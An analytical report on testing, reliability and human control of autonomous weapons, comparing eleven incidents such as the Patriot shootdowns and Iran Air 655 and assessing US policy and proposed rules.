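Updating a weapon can make its test record less useful because, strictly speaking, trials without failures are evidence only about the version tested. Some of that evidence still applies if engineers can show that the update affects only part of the weapon's behaviour. For instance, lowering the minimum target speed in Phalanx's rules changes only how the gun treats slow objects. Retraining a neural network, however, can alter every number in it, and its developers usually cannot predict which answers will change.

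A developer who can run 1,000 trials a month and releases a new version every month never has more than 1,000 trials on the current version. If none of them fails, the upper bound on that version's failure rate is 0.3%, however long the programme lasts. Pooling a year's 12,000 clean trials would lower the bound to 0.025%, but only if every version had the same failure rate, and the updates were meant to change how the weapon behaves.

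Engineers can rerun old tests on the new version, which is easy when they have recordings. This shows whether the new version has become worse at handling the old situations, but not how it handles situations that nobody recorded. The directive requires further testing of any change made after the initial operational tests, to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also look for new "operating states" (conditions the system can be in) and new ways of getting from one state to another.

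In the case of the Patriot that shot down the F/A-18, the order to keep launchers on standby created such a path without any new code. A rule that required new tests only after a software change would not have led to any. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests, and that monitoring might have caught the path if somebody had regarded the new procedure as such a change.

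The directive also requires testers to confirm that they can reprogram a weapon's learned software rapidly. A weapon that cannot change will fall behind the enemy, but each quick change leaves less time for testing. In 1991 the Patriot correction reached Dhahran a day too late to save 28 soldiers, and another round of trials would have delayed it further. Releasing a small correction to one calculation quickly is clearly right, but it is much less clear that a retrained recogniser should be released as quickly.

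### Waymo and the freeway closure

Waymo's driverless cars have a far longer record than any autonomous weapon. In the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

Yet that month California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

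The cars can have a good average injury rate and still fail occasionally, because freeway closures make up a tiny share of the 270 million miles and an error that injures nobody does not affect the injury rate. They evidently handled most situations very well but handled this one badly, even though any driver would expect roadworks on a freeway. Several cars made the same kind of mistake at once because they run similar software, which is a small example of a common-mode failure.

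Even a perfect record would only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If Waymo had driven all 270 million miles without a particular kind of failure, the 3/n rule would put that bound at one per 90 million miles. A weapon that fires only in war will collect evidence far more slowly than Waymo. Patriot crews fought 11 engagements in the whole 2003 invasion.

The failure in the closure was also easy to see and identify. Regulators could keep the cars off freeways and still let them run on city streets, just as a crew can switch off a weapon known to fail in fog when fog sets in. But when a weapon hits the wrong object behind enemy lines, the only people who know may be on the enemy's side.

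### Failures in American tests

The public record of American autonomous weapons consists mostly of press reports about things that went wrong. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. The boats were made by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In an earlier test, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error.

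In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures at Anduril. More than a dozen drone boats using its software had stopped responding in a Navy exercise that May, and sailors had warned of a risk to life. A ground test had damaged the engine of its Fury jet drone, and a test of its Anvil drone interceptor had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that it tests constantly and fails often, and that this is how it improves.

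Test failures are defensible, because a programme that reports none may have tested only easy conditions. But this defence holds only if the company finds out why each failure happened and the failures stop before soldiers depend on the weapon. Press reports rarely include information on either point.

These failures are better evidence about safe defaults than about unintended engagements, because none of them involved a weapon choosing the wrong target. According to the Journal, Anduril's boats rejected their commands and idled, as designers often intend when something goes wrong. An idle boat is harmless in an empty sea, but the Reuters case shows that it is a hazard if another boat is coming up behind it. A default that is safe in the conditions the designers had in mind may not be safe elsewhere. This also applies to holding fire, which was unsafe for the Stark's crew.

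### A smaller test office and an audit of ten projects

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges weapons independently of the people who develop and buy them. Under the directive, it oversees the standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides what retesting a changed weapon needs. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. The Pentagon's next budget request would have cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

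The armed services still test their own weapons, but the cuts reduce the number of people who can tell a service that its test was too easy. Nobody has shown that the cuts caused a weapon to go into use with a flaw, though any such flaw might take years to appear.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including systems that identify targets automatically.

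The answers, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* relays them, were mixed:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

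Most teams had taken at least first steps towards the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. GAO picked its ten projects, out of 378, from selected parts of the department, so they cannot show how common these problems are. Even in a random sample, three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The first answer is less worrying than it sounds, because a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them. The third answer matters more, because monitoring is how a programme learns that its weapon has moved outside the conditions in which it passed its tests, and the directive requires monitoring before fielding. The directive would not cover some of the ten projects, which were not weapons.

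The office responsible for the principles had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Its working council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out as of 22 October.

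### The case for speed

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and argues that rivals are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight.

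The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The 3/n rule measures reliability but provides almost no information about robustness. Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. Its purpose is to stop vendors from cutting off the military, but it would also keep them from quietly replacing the version that passed the tests.

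Officials argue for speed largely by pointing to the dangers of being late. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in an interview carried by Hindustan Times in November (*U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*) that drone warfare in Ukraine had caught the United States "flat-footed". By his account, the American stockpile has grown to about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million this year. The targeting guidance that Bloomberg revealed in June suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

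Delaying an available defence kills people when soldiers are under attack. Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month, and six more months of testing would have a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 50 people. The tests would save five lives on average, but 12 soldiers would die during the delay. If the flaw could bring down an airliner with 300 people on board, the tests would save 30 lives on average. The argument for speed is therefore strong at an isolated outpost under daily attack but weak near a civilian air route.

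Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and officials may grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he issued a corrected copy in November.

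Skipping a repeat review saves time without reducing safety when nothing relevant has changed, but a material change can be hard to recognise. Leaving a Patriot battery on for 100 hours would hardly have seemed like a material change in 1991, because the system and its use against incoming missiles stayed the same. Officials who consider only the equipment and its task might also overlook the change when a counter-drone gun moves from a desert base to one beside an airport.

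### Objections to the rewrite

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the 90-day deadline a week after the order. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had enough time to analyse the effects of its changes. He also argued that enemies might cause accidents on purpose. If an American weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American bases, its government might close them, so an adversary would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians there. The adversary would need to find only one condition in which the weapon fires at the wrong target.

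The letter was partly a warning about changes nobody had yet proposed. Horowitz was less concerned about the rewrite of the policy. He trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields, and he had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. His trust is reasonable, since soldiers are often the first people a bad weapon endangers. But the Army also had good reason to want a reliable Patriot in 2003, and the system still shot down friendly aircraft after the Army had trained its crews to trust it.

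Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. The Pentagon missed the presidential deadline as well. It had not issued a new directive by the end of September, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI's summary of a Washington Post story. There was no public sign of one as of 5 December 2026, so the 2023 version still applies.

The Pentagon is setting up a single command for its drone forces, which it wants operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports deadlines for guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for testing.

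### What the Senate would put into law

A directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the review process into its draft of the annual defence bill. The text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), proposed by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The defence bill was still before Congress in early December.

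Under the Coons-Reed bill, the independent test office would have to ensure that each covered weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. The bill would give the office this large duty just as the Pentagon proposed cutting most of its funding. Each approval would last three years, and the weapon would then need a new review. That is better than an approval with no end date, but three years is a long time for machine-learning software. The bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, without a test for similarity. A retrained target recogniser may mistake different objects for tanks than its predecessor did, even if the two look otherwise identical.

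The bill's exceptions are in one way wider than the directive's. The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from the senior review when they protect crewed ships or staffed bases. The bill exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks by objects, whatever the weapons protect. Its testing section covers only weapons under its general policy, which leaves out the exempt weapons, so the test office's new duty would not apply to them either. The directive's testing rules would still cover a Phalanx, but only as long as the Pentagon kept those rules. The drafters may not have intended this gap, and Congress could easily correct it.

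Another exception would let the defence secretary use a weapon without continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. Congressional defence committees would have 30 days to object. Such a finding would need good data on both weapons, collected in similar conditions. If the supervised weapon fails once in 1,000 uses, then by the 3/n rule the unsupervised one would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support the claim that it is more reliable.

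The committee's most useful addition may be a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so recording them would reveal problems sooner. To calculate failure rates from these reports, the Pentagon would also have to record how long each weapon spent in automatic mode.

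## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eleven incidents have public records detailed enough to compare. The comparison excludes the attack on the Stark because the frigate's gun was on standby, and the use of the Kargu-2 in Libya because nobody has established whom it hit.

| Incident | Condition nobody had specified | Route | Who or what decided to fire | Time available | Harm |
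|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Iran Air 655, 1988 | None; the system had the right altitude | Crew error | The captain | About 3 min 40 s | 290 killed |
| Phalanx, USS Jarrett, 1991 | A friendly ship's chaff nearby | Probably outside specified conditions | The gun, in automatic mode | Unknown | About four rounds hit USS Missouri; nobody hurt |
| Patriot, Dhahran, 1991 | About 100 hours of running | Coding error and outside specified conditions | Nobody; the battery did not fire | None; the Scud never showed as confirmed | 28 killed, 97 wounded |
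| Phalanx, Yugiri, 1996 | None | Crew error | Crew or gun; accounts differ | Half a second to over 20 s | Jet lost, two ejected |
| Patriot, Tornado, 2003 | A friendly jet that fitted broad missile rules | Outside specified conditions and failed IFF | The crew | About a minute | 2 killed |
| Patriot, F/A-18, 2003 | A false missile track, and "ready" in automatic mode | Outside specified conditions and crew error | The system, after an order to make ready | Under 10 s to abort | 1 killed |
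| Oerlikon, Lohatla, 2007 | None established | Malfunction | Nothing selected the soldiers | Unknown | 9 killed, 14 injured |
| Tor-M1, Flight PS752, 2020 | None; the launcher was probably misaligned | Wrong setting | The operator | Under 3 min | 176 killed |
| Aegis, USS Gettysburg, 2024 | None; the IFF was faulty | Malfunction and crew error | The captain | Not public | Jet lost, two ejected |
| Missile strike, Minab, 2026 | None; the target data were old | Human error | Commanders | Not public | Over 150 killed |
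| Russian drone, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Perhaps a building in its path | Unclear | People chose the station, software the tank | None after launch | 3 killed |

People chose the target in the three deadliest incidents, which account for more than nine in ten of the deaths. This is weak evidence that autonomous weapons are safer, because people approved most of the shots armed forces fired in those decades, and because an airliner or a school holds far more people than a fighter jet.

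In most of the cases, the person or program that decided to fire was already working from wrong or missing information because of, for example, a missing IFF reply, a misaligned launcher, an old target list or a false missile track. The cases differ more in whether anyone could still have caught the error. The Vincennes crew had the aircraft's correct altitude on a screen, while the Patriot officer in the F/A-18 case had only a few seconds to judge a false track.

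### The four premises and the record

The argument that a weapon can fire wrongly without malfunctioning has four premises: war is open-ended, a weapon's specification is finite, the weapon acts only on its specification, and people may be unable to step in.

The incidents only partly support the premise that no list of wartime conditions could be complete. Off Kuwait, at Dhahran and in both Patriot shootdowns, events went beyond what designers or commanders had provided for, but somebody could have filled most of these gaps. Chaff was ordinary equipment on warships. The Army had data on Patriot's clock two weeks before the Scud struck, and exercises had shown how badly IFF worked. Only the combination of conditions behind the F/A-18 shootdown would have been hard to list beforehand. The claim that no list could be complete rests instead on general reasoning about how quickly combinations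 of conditions multiply.

Accidents are hardly needed to show that the specification is finite, since anyone can read Phalanx's three tests. Patriot's treatment of the Tornado is direct evidence that a rule-based system acts only on its rules. The evidence on learned target recognition comes from tests and analogy, because no public combat case shows a drone misreading an image and attacking the wrong object on its own. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) illustrates the danger with invented scenarios, such as a system that is told to reduce the sound of gunfire and attacks building sites and fireworks. These scenarios show only that a failure is conceivable. The Vals tests are better evidence, though they involved no explosions.

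The F/A-18 case directly supports the premise about operators stepping in. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) gives a reason to expect more such cases. Aerospace research has found that automation can add to operators' mental workload and leave them struggling to understand the machine just when they need to intervene.

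No incident is an undisputed example of a weapon selecting a target and firing by itself in a situation its operators had not foreseen, with every part working and no crew mistake. The Jarrett incident comes closest, but the official account describes the burst as a malfunction. The F/A-18 case involves a crew mistake, since an officer gave the order that released the missile.

The F/A-18 case may be an even less clear example. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) writes that the system recommended the target and an operator approved it, despite information that it was not a missile. Scharre writes that the battery fired as soon as it came to "ready". He relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so their accounts are not independent. Hawley's version is still more convincing than Lewis's, because it explains what the order did and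 fits the official finding about broken launch procedures, while Lewis gives no source.

The conclusion is only that a wrong shot can happen, and one probable case is strong evidence for that. There were also warnings before 2003. According to Scharre, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory depends on two properties of systems, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly changes others, with little slack to absorb a fault.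 Perrow argued that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he therefore called normal.

Scharre describes how this happened at Three Mile Island:

1. A seal leaked, and moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve they needed closed. A repair tag hid the warning light.
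3. The reactor shut itself down but went on producing heat, and the pressure rose.
4. A relief valve opened to let off steam and stuck open. Its indicator light failed as well.

All of this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

The F/A-18 shootdown had the same structure. The pilot died only because a false track, the standby rule, automatic mode and a routine order coincided. The standby rule was a safety measure, which fits Perrow's claim that added safeguards make a system more complex and can cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues cite a 1966 accident at a Michigan reactor, where a piece of metal installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted.

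The Tornado shootdown fits the idea of a normal accident less well, although Scharre counts it as one too, because the poor state of IFF was a known fault that nobody had fixed. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) offer a better description in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, where they argue that organisations can drift towards disaster while completing every safety process. Their subject is AI developers, and their evidence comes from the Challenger space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had also followed its rules.

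Normal accident theory does not estimate how often accidents happen. A system with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has a 50% chance of at least one within about 69 years. At 0.1% a year, reaching 50% takes nearly 700 years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI system also requires an account of how its parts interact. Investigators have largely supplied one for the F/A-18 case, but nobody has published one for the drones in Ukraine.

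### The submarine safety programme

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, they were partly trying to explain how a group learns when it may not survive its first error. They credited leaders who put safety first, a shared culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and backups.

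Scharre's military example is SUBSAFE, the safety programme that the US Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) reports that inspectors had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints and found 14% below standard, which implied more than 400 bad joints. Under SUBSAFE, certification requires a written record of every relevant piece of design, material, manufacture and testing, even if the work itself was good.

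The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. At that rate it would have lost about 13 in the next 40 years, but it lost one, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Not all of the improvement is due to the SUBSAFE programme, since the submarines of 1915 were much cruder. Standards in the programme also slipped, and reviews in the mid-1980s found what Sullivan called "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success".

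Applied to weapons, Perrow's theory predicts that a fast, complicated system will eventually attack something by mistake however good its crew, and that some of the safeguards will contribute to the mistake. The high-reliability view predicts that forces with similar weapons will have very different safety records, with the best belonging to small, stable communities that train constantly and investigate near misses. Patriot's record in 2003 fits both views, because the system was complex and tightly coupled and the Army had cut its crews' training.

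There are good reasons to doubt that the submariners' success would carry over to weapons. SUBSAFE covers keeping water out and getting back to the surface, and leaves weapons safety to other programmes. Weapons also face enemies who deliberately look for weaknesses, a problem that does not arise in keeping out seawater. Dulac and colleagues add that the organisations in the high-reliability studies were never tightly coupled, because air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing. Scharre thinks it would be effectively impossible to apply SUBSAFE's rigour to all autonomous weapons across many forces and countries.

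Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered backups the only engineering remedy. Engineers can instead remove hazards, simplify a design or install interlocks, devices that physically block a dangerous action. The land version of Phalanx has a similar safeguard. According to Scharre, it automatically marks out a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and an operator then checks every target. A no-fire rule like this can prevent a whole class of accidents without anyone foreseeing each one.

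### Many copies of one mistake

A common-mode failure can defeat backups that look independent. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid power, and the tsunami it caused flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. Scharre worries that such a failure could make many identical weapons attack friendly forces on the same day. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake.

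Suppose an army flies 1,000 identical drones every day, and on average one attacks the wrong object. If their errors are independent, most days with any errors will have only one or two, and the chance of ten or more on a given day is about one in nine million. Now suppose the drones are perfect except on one day in 1,000, when some unusual condition makes all of them attack wrongly. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but about 69% of years would pass without an error, and in the others all 1,000 drones would fail together on at least one day.

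Suppose also that 1,000 human pilots each make a wrong attack one day in 100. Together they would average ten a day, ten times as many as the drones, but they would practically never make 1,000 in one day. A commander who compared only averages would choose the drones.

Nobody has publicly documented many weapons attacking the wrong targets together. Smaller shared failures have occurred, including the eight F-22s that lost their computers at the date line, Patriot's clock error and the IFF defect across the Navy's fleet. People are less independent of one another than Scharre suggests, since three Patriot crews with the same equipment and training all mistook the same false missile for a real one.

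The closest large-scale parallel comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% in minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but a war has no regulator who could do that. Autonomous weapons have not yet failed this way, perhaps partly because armed forces have seldom run large numbers of them without supervision. Ukraine's plan to put machine-learned recognition software on every drone at the front would increase the number of identical copies in use, though pilots would still choose the targets.

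### The CNA study

Lewis judged the real risk from common concerns about autonomous weapons to be low. The concerns were that AI would destroy humanity, that the weapons are unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Lewis argued that these assume technology that did not exist or overlook how armed forces work. Before anyone switches a weapon on, planning, rules of engagement, testing and training have already limited what it can do. In Afghanistan, commanders reduced civilian casualties by making difficult decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make in the moment.

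The incidents barely affect that judgment, because Lewis put unintended engagements in a different category, which he called serious and immediate. Anyone who cites the study to show that misfires are unlikely has misread it.

His confidence in the wider process is more open to question. The process responded within days of the Tornado shootdown, and Patriots killed no more friendly pilots once the Air Force controlled their permission to fire. But the process also produced the outdated file on the school in Minab and the standby rule that contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. The study also assumed that military AI would stay narrow, but by 2026 Central Command was reportedly using Claude, a general-purpose model, in its campaign.

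### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin, a roboticist, holds that autonomous systems could behave more ethically than soldiers do. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when unsure what it is looking at. It feels no anger, and it should be free of scenario fulfillment, the error that the Navy's advisers suspected on the Vincennes. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, he concedes that such systems will sometimes fail but would count it as a success if they made fewer mistakes than people. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he also argues that there may be a moral duty to use them if they reduce casualties.

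The incidents partly support the argument that a machine can hold fire when a crew that feels threatened would not. On the Vincennes in 1988, the ship's system recorded the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew got it wrong. The crews that shot at the airliner, the Tornado and the Super Hornets all believed they were defending themselves or their group. An unmanned launcher with nobody near it could have waited. But Patriot and Aegis protect people, so waiting puts lives at risk, as it did on the Stark. Staying calm would also not have corrected the launcher's direction error in Tehran.

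A fair comparison would also count the mistakes that people prevent. Scharre describes how, during the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a missile by its camera towards coordinates for a Serbian radar. Seconds before impact, the weapons officer saw what looked like a church and steered the missile into an empty field. To do the same, software would have needed a check for churches. Arkin's standard is sensible for average performance, but a fleet of identical machines could meet it for years and then all fail at once.

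### Reliability as a property of weapon, setting and user

Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability depends on the setting and the user, and so rejects a single reliability score. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a desert, where it will work better for a trained marine who keeps the sand out than for a novice. Wood also describes an anti-radiation missile that strikes a civilian transmitter because it homes in on the strongest signal. Wood holds that the missile has "predictably" misbehaved and that the fault lies with whoever fired it into an area with civilian transmitters.

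Much of the record fits this view. The Patriot at Dhahran would have tracked Scuds as designed if its crew had known how often to restart it. The responsible "user" therefore has to include the project office, which had not told the crew. The view also assumes that someone knows the weapon's limits. In the hypothetical case of the allied radar on the coast, the crew used the munition competently, but the situation changed after launch.

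Learned software makes the assumption harder to satisfy. Wood replies that assault dogs are opaque too, and can still be highly reliable. That is a good answer to the claim that nobody may use what they cannot fully explain. But a handler works with the same dog for years, while an update can replace a drone's recognition software overnight. The same software can also produce the same odd behaviour in 1,000 drones at once, which does not happen with dogs.

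### What the record leaves out

Almost all the figures that would settle these disputes are missing. There is no count of how often automatic weapons fired correctly, or how often crews or software rightly held fire. Few uses are known, and much of the other evidence is secret, including parts of the Navy's Gettysburg report.

Secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries. Eight of the eleven incidents involved American weapons or American forces. The United States has fought a great deal and uses many such systems, but it also publishes inquiries, which makes its forces look less safe than those that publish nothing.

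Dramatic failures are the most likely to become known. Suppose automatic weapons fire wrongly 40 times, killing someone in four of those cases, and the public learns of every fatal case but only one in 20 of the others. The public record would then contain about six incidents, four of them fatal. Anyone who relied on it would think such errors are much rarer, and much more often fatal, than they are.

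Armed forces could fill part of this gap. Lewis notes that they often fail to record or keep the data they generate. When analysts reviewed several hundred incidents that harmed civilians in Afghanistan, they learned how often misidentification had been the cause, which commanders had not recognised. They also found that drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties there.

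## What rules on human control would change

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Most proposals for human control include one or more of five measures: a person's approval of every shot, supervision by someone who can stop the weapon, limits on what it may attack and on where and for how long, a mechanism that switches it off, and a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict. The eleven incidents with detailed public records allow a rough test of each measure, but the right-hand column below is a judgement because nobody can rerun the incidents.

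| Form of control | In place when things went wrong | Incidents it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every shot | Iran Air 655, Tornado, Flight PS752, USS Gettysburg, Minab | F/A-18, perhaps USS Jarrett |
| Supervision with power to stop | F/A-18, presumably USS Jarrett | Perhaps some of the deaths at Lohatla |
| Limits on targets, area and time | F/A-18 (the standby order) | Dhahran, Tornado, USS Jarrett, perhaps Zaporizhzhia |
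| Self-deactivation | None | Dhahran, if the crew had then restarted the system |
| Ban on unpredictable effects | None | Perhaps Zaporizhzhia |

### Approval of every shot

The F/A-18 shootdown is the best case for requiring approval. According to Hawley, nobody decided to fire at the jet, because making a launcher ready was enough to release the missile. A separate firing command would have given the crew one more chance to stop. But the crew believed the false track was a missile, so they might have given the command anyway.

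A ship under attack has little time for an operator to approve firing. A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches the ship 12 seconds after it comes within 3,600 metres, the range at which the 1988 Phalanx engages. An operator who needs eight seconds to look at a track and approve firing uses two-thirds of that time. If two missiles arrive together, the operator doesn't have time to approve firing at both. A missile three times as fast hits in four seconds, before the operator can approve firing.

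Crews can get around this by approving earlier and more broadly, for instance by letting the gun fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed in the next ten minutes, but the gun is then in effect running in automatic mode.

Jamming creates a similar problem for drones. Once a jammer cuts the link, the pilot can no longer approve an attack, so the drone has to break off, attack without approval or rely on approval the pilot gave earlier. Ukrainian units normally rely on earlier approval. A rule that required a live link until impact would in effect protect every vehicle with a portable jammer, and would push success rates back towards the 10 to 20% that CSIS reports for manually piloted drones. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, but the cable limits their range and can snag.

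Human approval is also a weaker check when operators have too many targets to review. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from West Point's centre for the law of war, describes how Israeli operators in Gaza reviewed tens of thousands of people whom a program called Lavender had proposed as targets. They reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each, although the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

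A shortage of staff can hardly explain that pace. If the list held 30,000 names, 20 seconds each comes to 167 hours, about four working weeks for one person. Ten minutes each would have taken 5,000 hours, or the same four weeks for 30 people, and an army at war can find 30 reviewers. The extra time would have helped only if the reviewers had information besides the program's output.

### Supervision and the two-second problem

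Supervision takes less time than approval, but it can prevent less when the weapon is faster. The number of rounds a gun fires before its supervisor stops it is the rate of fire multiplied by the supervisor's reaction time.

A stop button limits a long failure, such as the one at Lohatla, much better than it prevents a short one. Later versions of Phalanx fire about 75 rounds a second, so a person who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and press stop will stop the gun after about 150 rounds. Two seconds is quick for someone who first has to work out that the target is wrong, and after five seconds the gun will have fired about 375. Early versions fired about 50 rounds a second, and if the Jarrett's burst lasted one second, it ended before anyone could have reacted.

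Crews have more time to intervene if they can do so from the moment the gun picks its target. The 1988 Phalanx ranks a missile flying at 300 metres per second about 18 seconds before engaging it, so a crew that can see the ranking has that long to object. On that basis, a rule requiring every supervised weapon to show its next target before it fires would be more useful than a rule requiring a stop button. It would help less when the target appears at short range, as a cloud of chaff may.

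Supervisors also have limited attention. If each drone needed 20 seconds of its supervisor's attention every five minutes, fifteen drones would take up all of the supervisor's time, and even with far fewer, some alerts would overlap and have to wait. Supervision also needs a working communications link, so jamming can block it as easily as it blocks approval.

### Limits on targets, area and time

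People set limits before the weapon operates on its own, so the limits don't depend on quick reactions or a radio link. Judging by this record, they look the most useful of the five.

A limit on running time would probably have let the battery at Dhahran track the Scud. A restart took at most 90 seconds, so restarting every eight hours would have left the battery unable to track missiles for at most about 0.3% of the time. A tighter description of enemy missiles, based on those Iraq was known to own, would probably have spared the Tornado, but it would also have let through any Iraqi missile that the intelligence services did not know about.

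For the Jarrett, the useful limit would have been a ban on firing in one direction. USS Missouri was about 270 metres long, and at four kilometres a ship of that length takes up about 4 degrees of the horizon. A 10-degree no-fire sector would have covered it and blocked less than 3% of the circle around the Jarrett. The drawbacks are that a missile could arrive from that direction, and that a person or a system has to keep moving the sector as the ships move.

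Time limits matter most for weapons that search. Suppose the intelligence is right when a munition takes off, but allied radars then arrive in its area at random and stay. A longer flight raises both the chance that an allied radar has arrived and the chance that the munition finds any radar that is there. While both chances are small, halving the flight time halves the number of enemy radars the munition finds but cuts attacks on allied ones to about a quarter. Short flights soon after fresh intelligence therefore lead to fewer attacks on allied radars, both per flight and per target destroyed.

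Limits can also go wrong, as the standby order for Patriot launchers did in 2003.

### Weapons that switch themselves off

In the December 2025 draft of its *Rolling text*, the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) asks states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself. Under this wording, a munition that goes dead when its battery runs out would presumably comply even if nobody could call it back.

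Self-deactivation helps with weapons that stay active after the information behind their use is out of date, such as mines or a munition still circling after an ally has moved in. It would have done little in most of the eleven incidents, where the mistake was over within minutes. Patriot at Dhahran is a partial exception, since an automatic shutdown after 20 hours would have forced the crew to restart the system.

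The mechanism that disarms a drone can fail. If one drone in 100 does not disarm, a force that loses 1,000 of them leaves about ten live warheads on the ground. Automatic shutdown may also be dangerous on a defensive weapon, because a ship whose gun has switched itself off is as exposed as the Stark was.

### A ban on effects that nobody can predict

The December draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in the circumstances of its use "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Tying the ban to circumstances is sensible, because the same gun could be lawful on the open sea and unlawful in a harbour.

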